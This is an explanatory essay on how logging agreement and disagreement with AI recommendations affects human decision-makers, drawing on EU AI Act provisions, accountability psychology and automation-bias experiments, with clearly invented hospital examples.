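# How logging agreement and disagreement with AI affects the people who decide

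## What gets logged when people decide with AI, and what accountability means

A decision log records what an AI system recommended and what the person who received the recommendation decided. Some logs also include the person's reason. A decision that differs from the recommendation is called an override. Organisations use these logs to trace errors and to show that a human was in charge, but logging may also change the decisions, because the person deciding knows that someone could read the entry later. Social scientists use the term "reactivity" for a change in behaviour caused by being measured.

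How logging changes people's decisions is an open question. A doctor or caseworker who expects someone to read the log might check the evidence more carefully, but might also agree with the AI because agreement is easier to defend, or keep a doubt private. Few researchers have compared decisions made with and without a log, so most of the evidence comes from studies that varied something similar, such as whether people had an audience, had to give reasons or faced a penalty.

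### One entry and four readers

The entry below is an invented example from a hospital where an AI system reads each chest X-ray before a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, decides what to do.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Chest X-ray, man aged 61, cough for six weeks |
| AI output | No suspicious finding (score 14 out of 100) |
| Decision | Refer for CT scan |
| Decided by | Dr Hall |
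| Reason (compulsory for overrides) | Faint density behind left collarbone, absent from last year's film |
| Time with image open | 3 min 50 s |
| Outcome, added seven weeks later | CT scan normal |

Hall's supervisor sees a scan that found nothing. Together with forty similar entries, it might mean that Hall is too cautious, or that Hall gets the harder films. The supervisor can conclude less from the recorded outcome than it seems. Suppose that one in twenty such densities is cancer, and that every doctor in the department would want all twenty patients scanned. Nineteen of the twenty overrides would then end in a normal scan, and each would look like a case where the machine was right.

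For an auditor checking whether human oversight exists in practice, Hall's override is good evidence that a doctor had the power to depart from the machine and used it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tells companies that an organisational chart proves nothing, and that they need to show who reviews, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next. Hall's entry records little beyond the reviewer's name. A long run of agreements would be harder to interpret, because five hundred entries in which Hall agreed within ten seconds could mean an accurate system or an inattentive doctor. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a single decision will rarely prove that someone relied too much on a machine, and suggest that expert witnesses could check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

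A court would usually see such an entry after something had gone wrong. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), which discusses American government agencies, distinguishes two things that outsiders need in order to hold officials to account: an understanding of the reasons and evidence behind a decision, and the identity of whoever is responsible for it. Hall's reason field serves the first need and the name serves the second. Suppose instead that the AI system had flagged a tumour and Hall had dismissed the flag. The stored output would then prove that there was a warning. Caputo lists "defensive documentation" among the burdens that decades of record-keeping rules have placed on agencies. That claim concerns institutions facing litigation, but a doctor who fills in a reason field with a lawyer in mind has a similar incentive to write defensively.

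Hall's reason is much more useful to the system's developer than Hall's name. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement when they monitor, retrain or update a system. This only works if people record what they really think. When doctors who doubt the output click "agree" anyway, the developer will count the clicks as evidence of accuracy, and the errors the doctors noticed will never reach the training data.

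### The EU's rules on logs and oversight

One legal reason to keep such records is the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. *Article 12* (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the system runs. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to competent people with training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.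 Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including education, asylum and criminal proceedings. For AI in products covered by existing EU safety law (Annex I), the start is now 2 August 2028. These products include medical devices, so Hall's X-ray system would probably be among them. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The October 2026 update of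 the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The log the Act describes is also less detailed than Hall's entry. Article 12 names specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database: the time of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for everything else. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors don't show how people exercised oversight. It proposes adding fields for oversight checkpoints and for who owned the final decision.

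These three articles also do not specify how an organisation should review an override. They require awareness of automation bias and the power to disagree, but leave the employer free to use the disagreements to improve the software, coach staff or discipline them. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the explicit duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, the company that supplies the system, while the deployer controls several causes of the bias, such as workload and training. They warn that some providers may treat adding a notice as enough, and that others may have an incentive to design systems that encourage too many corrections. They also expect experts to use the Act's records when a court asks whether automation bias occurred, so a log meant for tracing the system could become evidence about its user's attention.

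### Features of a log that could change behaviour

An employer makes several choices when setting up a decision log, and each could change what a person stands to gain or lose by disagreeing with the AI.

An override is visible later only if the system keeps the AI output. Without that output, a later reader would find Hall's referral but no sign that it went against the AI output. Keeping the output exposes a doctor who dismissed a correct warning. It also protects a doctor who followed a wrong all-clear, or at least gives that doctor evidence to cite.

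If the log includes names, it shows how Hall responded to the AI as well as how the department did overall. Pooled records can still show that radiologists reject a certain type of alert half the time, which may be all a developer needs, but a supervisor can't use them to praise or blame individuals.

Hall's hospital requires a reason only for overrides, so disagreeing means writing a sentence that someone can quote later, while agreeing takes one click. Such a rule could reduce overrides because people fear blame or simply because typing is tedious, and a researcher would have to separate the two causes. Requiring a reason for agreement too would remove this difference, but might produce hundreds of identical sentences. Targets could also influence people's choices. The UK Home Office told the ICO, the country's information regulator, that staff who use IPIC, a tool that recommends immigration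 cases for action, can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either.

The threat an entry poses also depends on who reads it, and is small for software engineers but greater for the person who renews contracts. If Hall believes that this person championed the AI system, agreeing is an easy way to please them, but Hall has no such easy way to please a reader whose views are unknown.

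Finally, some log entries get an outcome much later than others, or never get one. Hall ordered a scan, so the result came back in seven weeks. Had Hall accepted the all-clear, nobody would have scanned the man, and a missed tumour might have surfaced two years later in another hospital. When the system gives an all-clear, the doctor's false alarms are therefore logged quickly, but any miss the doctor accepts is logged late or never. When the system raises an alarm and the doctor dismisses it, no test follows, and any later news of the patient is likely to be bad.

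### Accountability and related terms

Accountability is a person's expectation that they may have to explain a decision to someone who can reward or punish them. A log does not create this expectation if people know that nobody reads it. A supervisor who asks about odd cases at the end of every shift creates it without a log. Experiments on accountability therefore apply to logging only to the extent that a log makes people expect questions.

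Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a decision, so the supervisor checks whether Hall compared the film with last year's. Under outcome accountability, they answer for how the decision turned out, so the supervisor counts the scans that found nothing. Hall's entry would pass a process review but might fail an outcome review.

Justification pressure is the felt need to have a defensible reason for a decision, whether or not it is the best decision. It can lead to a defensive decision, in which someone chooses the option that is easiest to defend over the one they believe is best for the person affected. This depends largely on anticipated blame, the blame that the decision-maker expects if things go badly. The log entry would be the same whether Hall ordered the scan because the density looked worrying, or thought it harmless and ordered the scan because a needless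 CT brings less blame than a missed cancer.

Automation bias here means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence. For example, a radiologist might barely look at a film because the system raised no alarm. This bias is much older than current AI and is well documented in aviation. Laux and Ruschemeier report that psychologists mainly treat it as a problem of attention, and they list tiredness, workload, interface design and the user's accountability for outcomes among the factors. Conformity differs from automation bias in that the radiologist studies the film and sees a density that the AI did not flag, but agrees with the AI anyway because agreeing is safer or easier. A reminder to pay attention would not help in that case, and a log may not show which of the two happened.

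Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so measuring it requires knowing which advice was right. A later scan can often show whether advice about a tumour was correct. Fairness is harder to establish, as an example in Laux and Ruschemeier shows. The provider of a hiring system promises that the selection rate for a minority group will be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent. The result is unfair by the provider's standard, but a human reviewer may still judge the process fair. Unless the correct answer can be established, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who accepted the result relied too much on the system.

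### Three predictions

Suppose a hospital's AI gives advice on 1,000 films and is right on 900 of them. Each decision is yes or no, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The percentages below are invented to illustrate each prediction.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 90% | 40% | 870 |
| Log, more careful reasoning | 90% | 25% | 885 |
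| Log, conformity with the machine | 96% | 60% | 904 |

If logging makes people reason more carefully, they should reject wrong advice more often without rejecting more of the right advice. If it makes them conform, they should accept both more often. The last column shows that conformity produces the most correct decisions, because the system is usually right and the doctors override it less. But they also catch only 40 of its 100 errors, down from 60, and catching those errors is the reason for having a doctor in the process. A study that reports only overall accuracy, or only the number of overrides, can't be used to distinguish better judgment from conformity.

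Both acceptance rates could also fall if doctors start overriding the AI to prove that they are paying attention. Laux and Ruschemeier worry about this overcorrection, which would count against all three predictions.

The remaining prediction, suppressed disagreement, is that doctors' private judgments will differ from the ones they record. The log alone can't show this, because recorded decisions could match the conformity row exactly even if the doctors' own opinions were the same as they would be without a log. A researcher would need a second measurement, such as a confidential reading of the same film that the hospital never sees. Conformity and suppressed disagreement can also occur together, and the second measurement would then show how much the doctors' own judgments have changed, beyond what they record. Different rules might lead doctors to speak up about a density they see but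 keep quiet about, but doctors who have stopped looking would have nothing to report.

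## Justifying the method or answering for the result: the laboratory evidence

Psychologists were testing whether accountability makes people reason more carefully decades before employers began to log disagreements with AI. In the best-known review of this work, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability is most likely to improve thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. People must also believe that the audience has a legitimate reason to ask, and that it cares about accuracy and about how they reached their judgment. Tetlock later said in an interview with Beck (2017), *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment at all.

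### Why the conditions matter

The timing of accountability matters because people who have not yet decided can still change their minds. Once they have committed, they put most of their effort into justifying their decision, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, describes a mock murder trial in which accountability improved people's judgments only if they learned of it before seeing the evidence.

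Someone who knows what the audience thinks can simply adopt that view instead of weighing the evidence, a shortcut that Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. If the audience's views are unknown, the person has to imagine objections from several sides, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism.

Legitimacy affects whether people cooperate. Lerner and Tetlock warned that people who suspect an illegitimate audience of trying to influence their beliefs may assert their own views more forcefully or lose interest in the task. In *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016) write that statistical models that estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' test scores can be fair if they are well designed, but that teachers' suspicion could still stop the models from improving teaching. Similarly, a radiologist who thinks the hospital records overrides to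 justify cutting jobs might fill in the log carelessly, even if the hospital only wants to improve the software.

People gain little by flattering an audience that cares about accuracy. If the audience also asks about the process, they focus on something they control, such as whether they compared a film with last year's. A demand for good results adds pressure without any guidance on how to achieve them. Gill and colleagues suggest that the resulting stress uses up mental effort, which may be why outcome accountability sometimes does not lead people to adopt more demanding strategies.

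Gill and colleagues also list four things that can make people feel accountable: being watched, knowing that others can trace an act to them, expecting to have to give reasons, and expecting an evaluation with consequences. A log that stores names but that no manager opens provides only the second. A compulsory reason field adds the third, and using the entries in an annual appraisal adds the fourth. Most experiments introduce several of these at once, so their results rarely show which feature of a log would matter.

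### Known and unknown audiences

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested the first two conditions together. The researchers asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They told some participants that their answers would stay anonymous. The others signed their names and expected to explain their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The researchers described this partner as consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or gave no description.

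The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their positions on a scale, while the other half did the reverse. All of them knew from the start whether they would have to explain themselves. Coders rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 meant a one-sided view and 3 meant that the writer recognised at least two perspectives without connecting them. The position scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal positions.

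| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those facing an unknown audience reasoned in the most complex way, and those facing a known audience moved their positions towards that audience's. People who stated a position first were then defending an answer they could no longer change, and accountability made their later thoughts simpler, whoever the audience was.

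People shifted towards a known audience's views only if they had first spent time writing down their thoughts, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be nearly automatic. This suggests that they persuaded themselves by imagining the partner's arguments. When the researchers adjusted for the thoughts people had listed, the shift shrank but did not disappear, so some participants probably also stated a position more agreeable than their notes. Tetlock told Beck that some people snap back to their earlier views once the audience has gone. The experiment did not test for this, but a confidential second reading of the same X-ray would.

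The drift matters for decision logs because the people who conformed in this experiment put effort into it and were at least partly sincere. If a doctor knows that the boss trusts the AI, more time and a box for reasons might help the doctor find good arguments for the AI's answer.

The experiment is limited evidence about judgment. Opinions on the death penalty have no correct answer, so the scores measure how people reasoned, not whether they were right. The average of 2.05 is also low on a seven-point scale. Better evidence on errors comes from earlier experiments that Tetlock and colleagues cite, in which accountable people relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident when predicting how others would behave. The partner in the 1989 study was also a fellow participant with no say over anyone's pay or career. An employer has that power and would probably influence people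 more.

### The audience behind a decision log

An AI system's stored answer gives every later reader the same point of comparison, but the system is not the audience, because nobody has to explain anything to it. Whether the audience's views count as "known" depends on what the person deciding believes about the reader. For the same AI output and log entry, Tetlock's results predict conformity if Dr Hall answers to a head of department who championed the system, and more careful thought if Hall answers to an outside auditor who might question careless agreement as readily as careless disagreement.

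Laboratory studies probably overstate how well accountability would work under such a head of department. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most experimenters who hold people accountable for their process deliberately hide what they regard as a good process. People then have to find a method that almost anyone would accept, which encourages balanced thinking. Organisations usually publish their standards and train people in them, so an employee can satisfy a reviewer by following the accepted procedure, even if it is defective. If a hospital's accepted procedure is "follow the AI unless you can prove it wrong", a review of Hall's process would push Hall towards following the AI.

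Patil and colleagues also note that in experiments on outcome accountability, participants often knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a statistical model's predictions or with experts' judgments. A manager who counts how often each doctor agrees with the AI makes a similar comparison, but the doctor sees the AI's answer before responding and can match it with one click.

Experienced professionals respond to such pressures too. *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting about an advertisement in an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies. It reports that accountability did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to.

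The order of steps in the software could also matter. In Hall's hospital the reason field opens after the doctor has chosen to override, which resembles the position-first groups in the 1989 experiment. The reason Hall types may then be a one-sided defence, even if Hall weighed both sides beforehand. Some systems could instead ask doctors to record their own reading before they see the AI output. Any drift towards the AI would then be easier to notice, but doctors would also have a position to defend and might cling to it when the AI is right. None of these experiments included a machine's advice, so these are predictions.

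### The case for judging the process

By the late 1990s, most psychologists who had compared the two kinds of accountability favoured judging people on their process. In one of the main studies, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked participants to judge other people's attitudes and state how likely their answers were to be right. Outcome accountability added noise, so judgments varied more for reasons unrelated to the cases.

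Noise does damage even when it cancels out on average. Suppose that seven in ten densities of a certain kind are harmless. One doctor always puts the chance that such a density is harmless at 70 per cent. Another says 50 per cent half the time and 90 per cent the other half, for films that look the same. The Brier score, a common measure of error in probability judgments, takes the gap between the stated probability and what happened for each possible answer, squares the gaps and adds them up. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident and wrong one. The steady doctor's average score is

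2 × (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.42.

The other doctor's swings of 20 percentage points add 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, for a total of 0.50. A doctor who knew nothing and said 50 per cent every time would also score 0.50.

Process accountability did better in these experiments, but the benefit was narrow. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no change in overall accuracy. Calibration improved in the first experiment, so that, for example, events people gave a 70 per cent chance happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. In the second, people became better at discrimination, or giving higher probabilities to the things that turned out to be true. They also used irrelevant information more often.

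Patil and colleagues cite other experiments in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly and reduced their tendency to keep investing in a failing plan because they had already spent so much on it. But they also suggest that some of the advantage may come from how researchers treated participants rather than what they judged them on. Researchers usually promised process-accountable participants an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which may have come across as respect. Many outcome-accountable participants got only a bonus for good results, with no interview. A friendly review of outcomes and a hostile review of reasons could therefore reverse the advantage.

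### Simple tasks, complex tasks and no effect

The advantage also depends on the kind of judgment. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people learned to predict a number from several clues. In "elemental" tasks, each clue adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so people can do well by working out how much each one counts. In "configural" tasks, the clues interact. For example, a shadow on a lung might mean little in one patient but a great deal in a smoker. People often handle these tasks by remembering similar cases.

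Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability in the elemental tasks but not in the configural ones. De Langhe and colleagues argue that having to justify a process improves the analytical weighing of clues but does not improve memory of past cases. An experienced radiologist who recognises a pattern from thousands of earlier films may rely heavily on memory, and so might gain less from a reason field than a clerk who checks an application against a list of criteria.

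Hoffmann and colleagues then tested whether people do better when they have to justify their process than when they don't. Participants looked at drawings of bugs and estimated how poisonous each one was from its legs, antennae, wings and spots. They made 250 estimates and learned the right answer after each. In one group, participants had to explain 20 of these estimates in writing, without knowing in advance which ones. Each explanation had to let another person reproduce the estimate, and better explanations gave the writer a higher chance of winning a €50 voucher.

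In the first experiment, with 144 participants, the features combined by multiplication, which favours relying on memory. The researchers expected justification to push people towards weighing the features one by one and so make them less accurate. In the second, with 110 participants, the features added up, and they expected justification to help. In both experiments, justification changed neither accuracy nor people's strategies. In the final test of the second experiment, the data were about eleven times as likely if justification brought no improvement as if it did. People who wrote better explanations were no more accurate.

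Only confidence changed. People were slightly less sure of an estimate when they had just had to explain it, but they were no less sure of the estimates before or after it. If the same happens with AI advice, a doctor who has to write a reason might briefly feel less sure about that case. The bug experiments offered no advice, so they can't show whether the doctor would then switch to the AI's answer.

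Hoffmann and colleagues' requests for reasons were more like a log's reason field than an interview is, but they came at random, whereas Hall has to explain only disagreements. All participants earned money for accurate estimates, so even those who explained nothing had a reason to care about results. The researchers suggest that the difference found in older studies may arise because outcome accountability makes judgments worse, while process accountability leaves them much the same. They also admit that 20 explanations may have been too few to change anyone's approach.

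### Ten months of forecasting

All these laboratory studies were short. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, but a batter may learn from many swings. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this possibility in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Over ten months, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and update their forecasts as events unfolded.

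Everyone in the main comparison received the same forecasting training. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of accountability. Outcome-accountable forecasters received scores only for accuracy. Process-accountable forecasters received scores for their method. Half of that score was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as frequent updating and reading linked news stories, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. The researchers told this group that bad luck on a question would not lower their scores. A hybrid group received both scores, weighted equally.

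| Accountability | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts (lower is better) | Written reasons that led a reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, and its lead over process accountability grew with time. The gap between individual forecasters was much smaller, at about 0.018 points. The lead may have grown partly because outcome-accountable people were free to drop a recommended method that wasn't working. Another possible reason is that they received accuracy scores about three times a month, while process-accountable people saw a detailed breakdown of theirs only at the end of the season, though everyone learned how each question turned out.

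Forecasters with no accountability did much worse than a comparison group held accountable for outcomes, scoring 0.411 against 0.282. Accountability may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers had not matched the two groups well or assigned people to the no-accountability group at random. That group also received no training or feedback. An extra comparison suggested that the training made little difference, but the feedback could explain much of the gap, because people who never learn their scores have less to learn from.

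Reasons written by process-accountable forecasters persuaded more readers to update their forecasts, and the updates improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons. A reason field in a log could therefore help colleagues and developers even if it doesn't help the person who fills it in.

Chang and colleagues' forecasters had unusually good conditions for learning from results, because every question had a clear answer within months. Hall's log is far less complete, since some outcomes arrive late or never. A hospital that used such a log to hold staff accountable for outcomes would put them under the same pressure as the tournament's forecasters without giving them most of the information those forecasters had.

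### Why the 2022 meta-analysis disagrees with the older view

In *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, Sharon and colleagues (2022) combined the results of nine experiments from seven studies and found no significant difference overall between outcome and process accountability. The average difference was 0.09 standard deviations in favour of outcome accountability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 in its favour to 0.03 in favour of process accountability.

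This average combines two opposite results. Outcome accountability was ahead by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments that the researchers classed as complex, while process accountability was ahead by 0.96 in the three simple ones. This pattern fits both De Langhe and colleagues' studies and the forecasting tournament, but it is not independent support, since both are among the nine experiments.

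The split between simple and complex tasks also depends on fine judgments. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated each task's complexity. Predicting job applicants' performance at abstract thinking got 2 points and counted as complex, while predicting similar applicants' performance at orderly work got 1 point and counted as simple. Inventing ideas for a new product got 0. Results still varied widely within both groups of tasks, so complexity leaves much unexplained. Some sample sizes in the published table also look wrong. The table lists groups of 207 and 215 people for both the forecasting tournament and an unrelated computer simulation, and its sample sizes add up to more than the stated total of 1,080 participants.

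Much of the disagreement with the older view comes from the choice of studies. Sharon and colleagues searched for papers whose title or abstract used the terms for both kinds of accountability, and all the papers they included appeared between 2002 and 2017. They left out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's paper because it lacked the averages and standard deviations they needed. Many of the older studies also measured something else, such as calibration, thoroughness or resistance to a particular bias. The bug experiments suggest that a person can search more thoroughly and still perform no better.

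The meta-analysis also does not test most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. It compares accountability for process with accountability for outcomes, but does not compare known with unknown audiences, or warnings given before a decision with questions asked afterwards. The evidence for those conditions has to be judged separately. The general advice to judge people on process and never on outcomes now has weaker support. Process accountability is best supported where people can state good practice in advance, and outcome accountability where they face changing problems and get frequent, complete feedback.

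### One override, reviewed twice

Few hospital logs provide that kind of feedback on single cases. In another invented example, an AI system flags a small nodule in a patient's lung and recommends a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sample with a needle. Dr Hall overrides the recommendation and books a second scan in three months. Hall writes: "Smooth, same size as three years ago. Severe emphysema, so biopsy is risky."

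Suppose 20 in 1,000 patients like this one have cancer. Giving all 1,000 a biopsy would seriously injure 50. Waiting three months would seriously harm 2, because their cancer would spread, and Hall's patient turns out to be one of them. Waiting would still be the better choice even if each harm from waiting counted ten times as heavily as an injury from a biopsy, because the 2 harms would then count as 20, against 50 for the biopsies.

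A supervisor who reviews the reasons before seeing the result asks what Hall knew at the time. Hall compared the nodule with an older scan, considered the danger of the biopsy and arranged a follow-up. The supervisor approves the override and would do the same for the other 999 patients.

A supervisor who judges by the result sees that the AI recommended a biopsy, Hall refused it and the patient had cancer, and so faults the override. The same supervisor would have approved an identical decision if the patient had not had cancer. A colleague who dismissed the alert without opening the image would also look competent in 998 cases out of 1,000. If a hundred doctors each made forty sound overrides of this kind, about eight of the doctors would have at least one patient who came to serious harm.

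Gersen and Stephenson (2014) explain in *Over-Accountability* that even a fully rational reviewer who lacks information will sometimes reward bad actions over good ones. Hall's supervisor could do this by blaming Hall for every harm that follows an override but usually excusing harm that follows agreement, because the machine recommended the biopsy. Overriding would then bring Hall blame in 2 cases per 1,000. If the supervisor blames Hall for fewer than 2 of the 50 biopsy injuries, agreeing brings Hall less blame, although it harms 25 times as many patients.

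Pooling the outcomes of thousands of similar cases would correct the mistake. The hospital could see that waiting harmed far fewer patients than biopsies did, provided it recorded injuries after agreement as carefully as injuries after overrides. Reviewing Hall's reasons protects Hall in a single case, but only if the supervisor accepts good reasons for disagreeing. If the hospital defines good process as following the AI, Hall would fail that review too, even if the patient never had cancer.

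## Holding people accountable for how they use a decision aid

In the experiments described so far, people received no advice from a machine. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick began to test accountability in simulated cockpits that had an automated aid. They suspected that people with such an aid would stop checking their instruments, and wanted to know whether people who expected to answer for their performance would keep checking.

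### An aid that failed on purpose

Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA on related experiments. Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also watched several gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced these events on the screen and told the students what to do.

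In an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had a decision aid, the researchers programmed the aid to miss 6 of the 100 events and to give 6 instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake. They could catch every one by checking the gauges and the map, which they knew were always right.

Students with the aid often didn't look, and they missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without it missed only 0.18. They also followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. Psychologists call the misses omission errors and the wrong actions commission errors. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because the aid was usually right.

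Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that people in a simulated cockpit were significantly less likely to show automation bias if they saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. In a fuller experiment, described in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told different groups of students that they would answer for their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed or their joystick tracking. Another group did not expect to answer for any of these. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions, but those who answered for speed or tracking showed no such improvement.

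The effects of a decision log could depend on which fields its reader cares about. If Dr Hall's manager looks only at the time spent on each film, Hall has a reason to work faster but no new reason to check the AI.

Skitka's report also covers cheaper remedies. In an experiment with 144 students, some worked alone and some in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. The researchers also varied the training:

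| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students may check the aid | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Students must check, and learn how people over-rely on such aids | 2.59 |

Only the training about over-reliance made a significant difference. The word "Verify" and a second crew member had no effect, and none of the remedies reduced the number of missed events. Accountability for accuracy reduced both kinds of error, although effect sizes are hard to compare across separate experiments.

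These simulations were a favourable setting for accountability and broadly met Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Every disagreement could also be settled by checking the gauges, so a student who did so could reject a wrong instruction without risking rejecting a right one. The results therefore show that accountable people checked more, but not that they judged better when the evidence was unclear. Hall, for example, can look at a faint density for ten minutes and still not know whether the AI is right.

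A later experiment used a less reliable aid. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated military task, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the poorer aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. Total errors don't show whether those students rejected more wrong advice or relied less on the aid overall.

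### Professional pilots

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots of aircraft with electronic displays flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The accountability instruction had no significant effect on their performance. In a post hoc analysis, pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation made fewer errors.

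The pilots may have learned nothing new from the instruction, since airline pilots already expect questions after an incident. Or the instruction may have helped a little, but the experiment failed to detect the effect.

The link between feeling accountable and making fewer errors does not show that one caused the other. Suppose 20 of 40 pilots are careful by temperament and make one error each, while the other 20 make three each. Sixteen of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, as do four of the less careful ones. The pilots who feel accountable then average 1.4 errors and the rest average 2.6, even though the feeling had no effect on anyone's flying. The averages differ because the careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

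It may also be that checking their instruments often makes pilots feel more accountable, rather than the reverse. The researchers found the pattern only after their planned comparison had shown no effect, so it is more likely to be due to chance than if they had predicted it. An airline might do well to hire pilots who already feel accountable, but these results give it little reason to expect that a log would make pilots feel that way.

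### Being told that the decision is yours

Reminding staff that they are responsible for the final decision may not make them more careful. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer and colleagues tested such a reminder with people who chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants received only general information about the system. Others also learned that it could make errors, or that they themselves were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors made people check the applicants' data more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not.

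People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this correlation has the same weakness as the pilots' answers. The warning made people rate their own decisions more highly, which is not evidence that they chose better.

The reminder may have failed because responsibility is not the same as accountability. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes responsibility as an obligation set in advance. Reminding people of that obligation doesn't make them expect questions about how they carried it out.

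Wilkins also pointed out that in earlier experiments the researcher was present and acted as an authority figure. Most people whose decisions are logged work without one present, so Wilkins ran an experiment without such a figure. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data, so the groups differed both in whether they expected questions and in whether they thought a record existed.

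The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures, which were the number of resources shared, the players' scores and the partner's scores. This is weak evidence in such a small experiment. The groups felt about equally prepared to justify their decisions, which was Wilkins's measure of accountability, and they reported similar workloads. The game also had no right or wrong advice to accept or reject, so the experiment can't show whether people relied on the machine more appropriately.

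In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) cite a survey of business managers in which the pressure of responsibility was associated with less appropriate use of AI advice. The survey measured only how managers said they would behave.

### Paying people to be right

A bonus for accuracy gives people a reason to get the answer right without making them worry about whether they can defend it. Experiments with bonuses therefore help show how much of accountability's effect might come from caring about the result.

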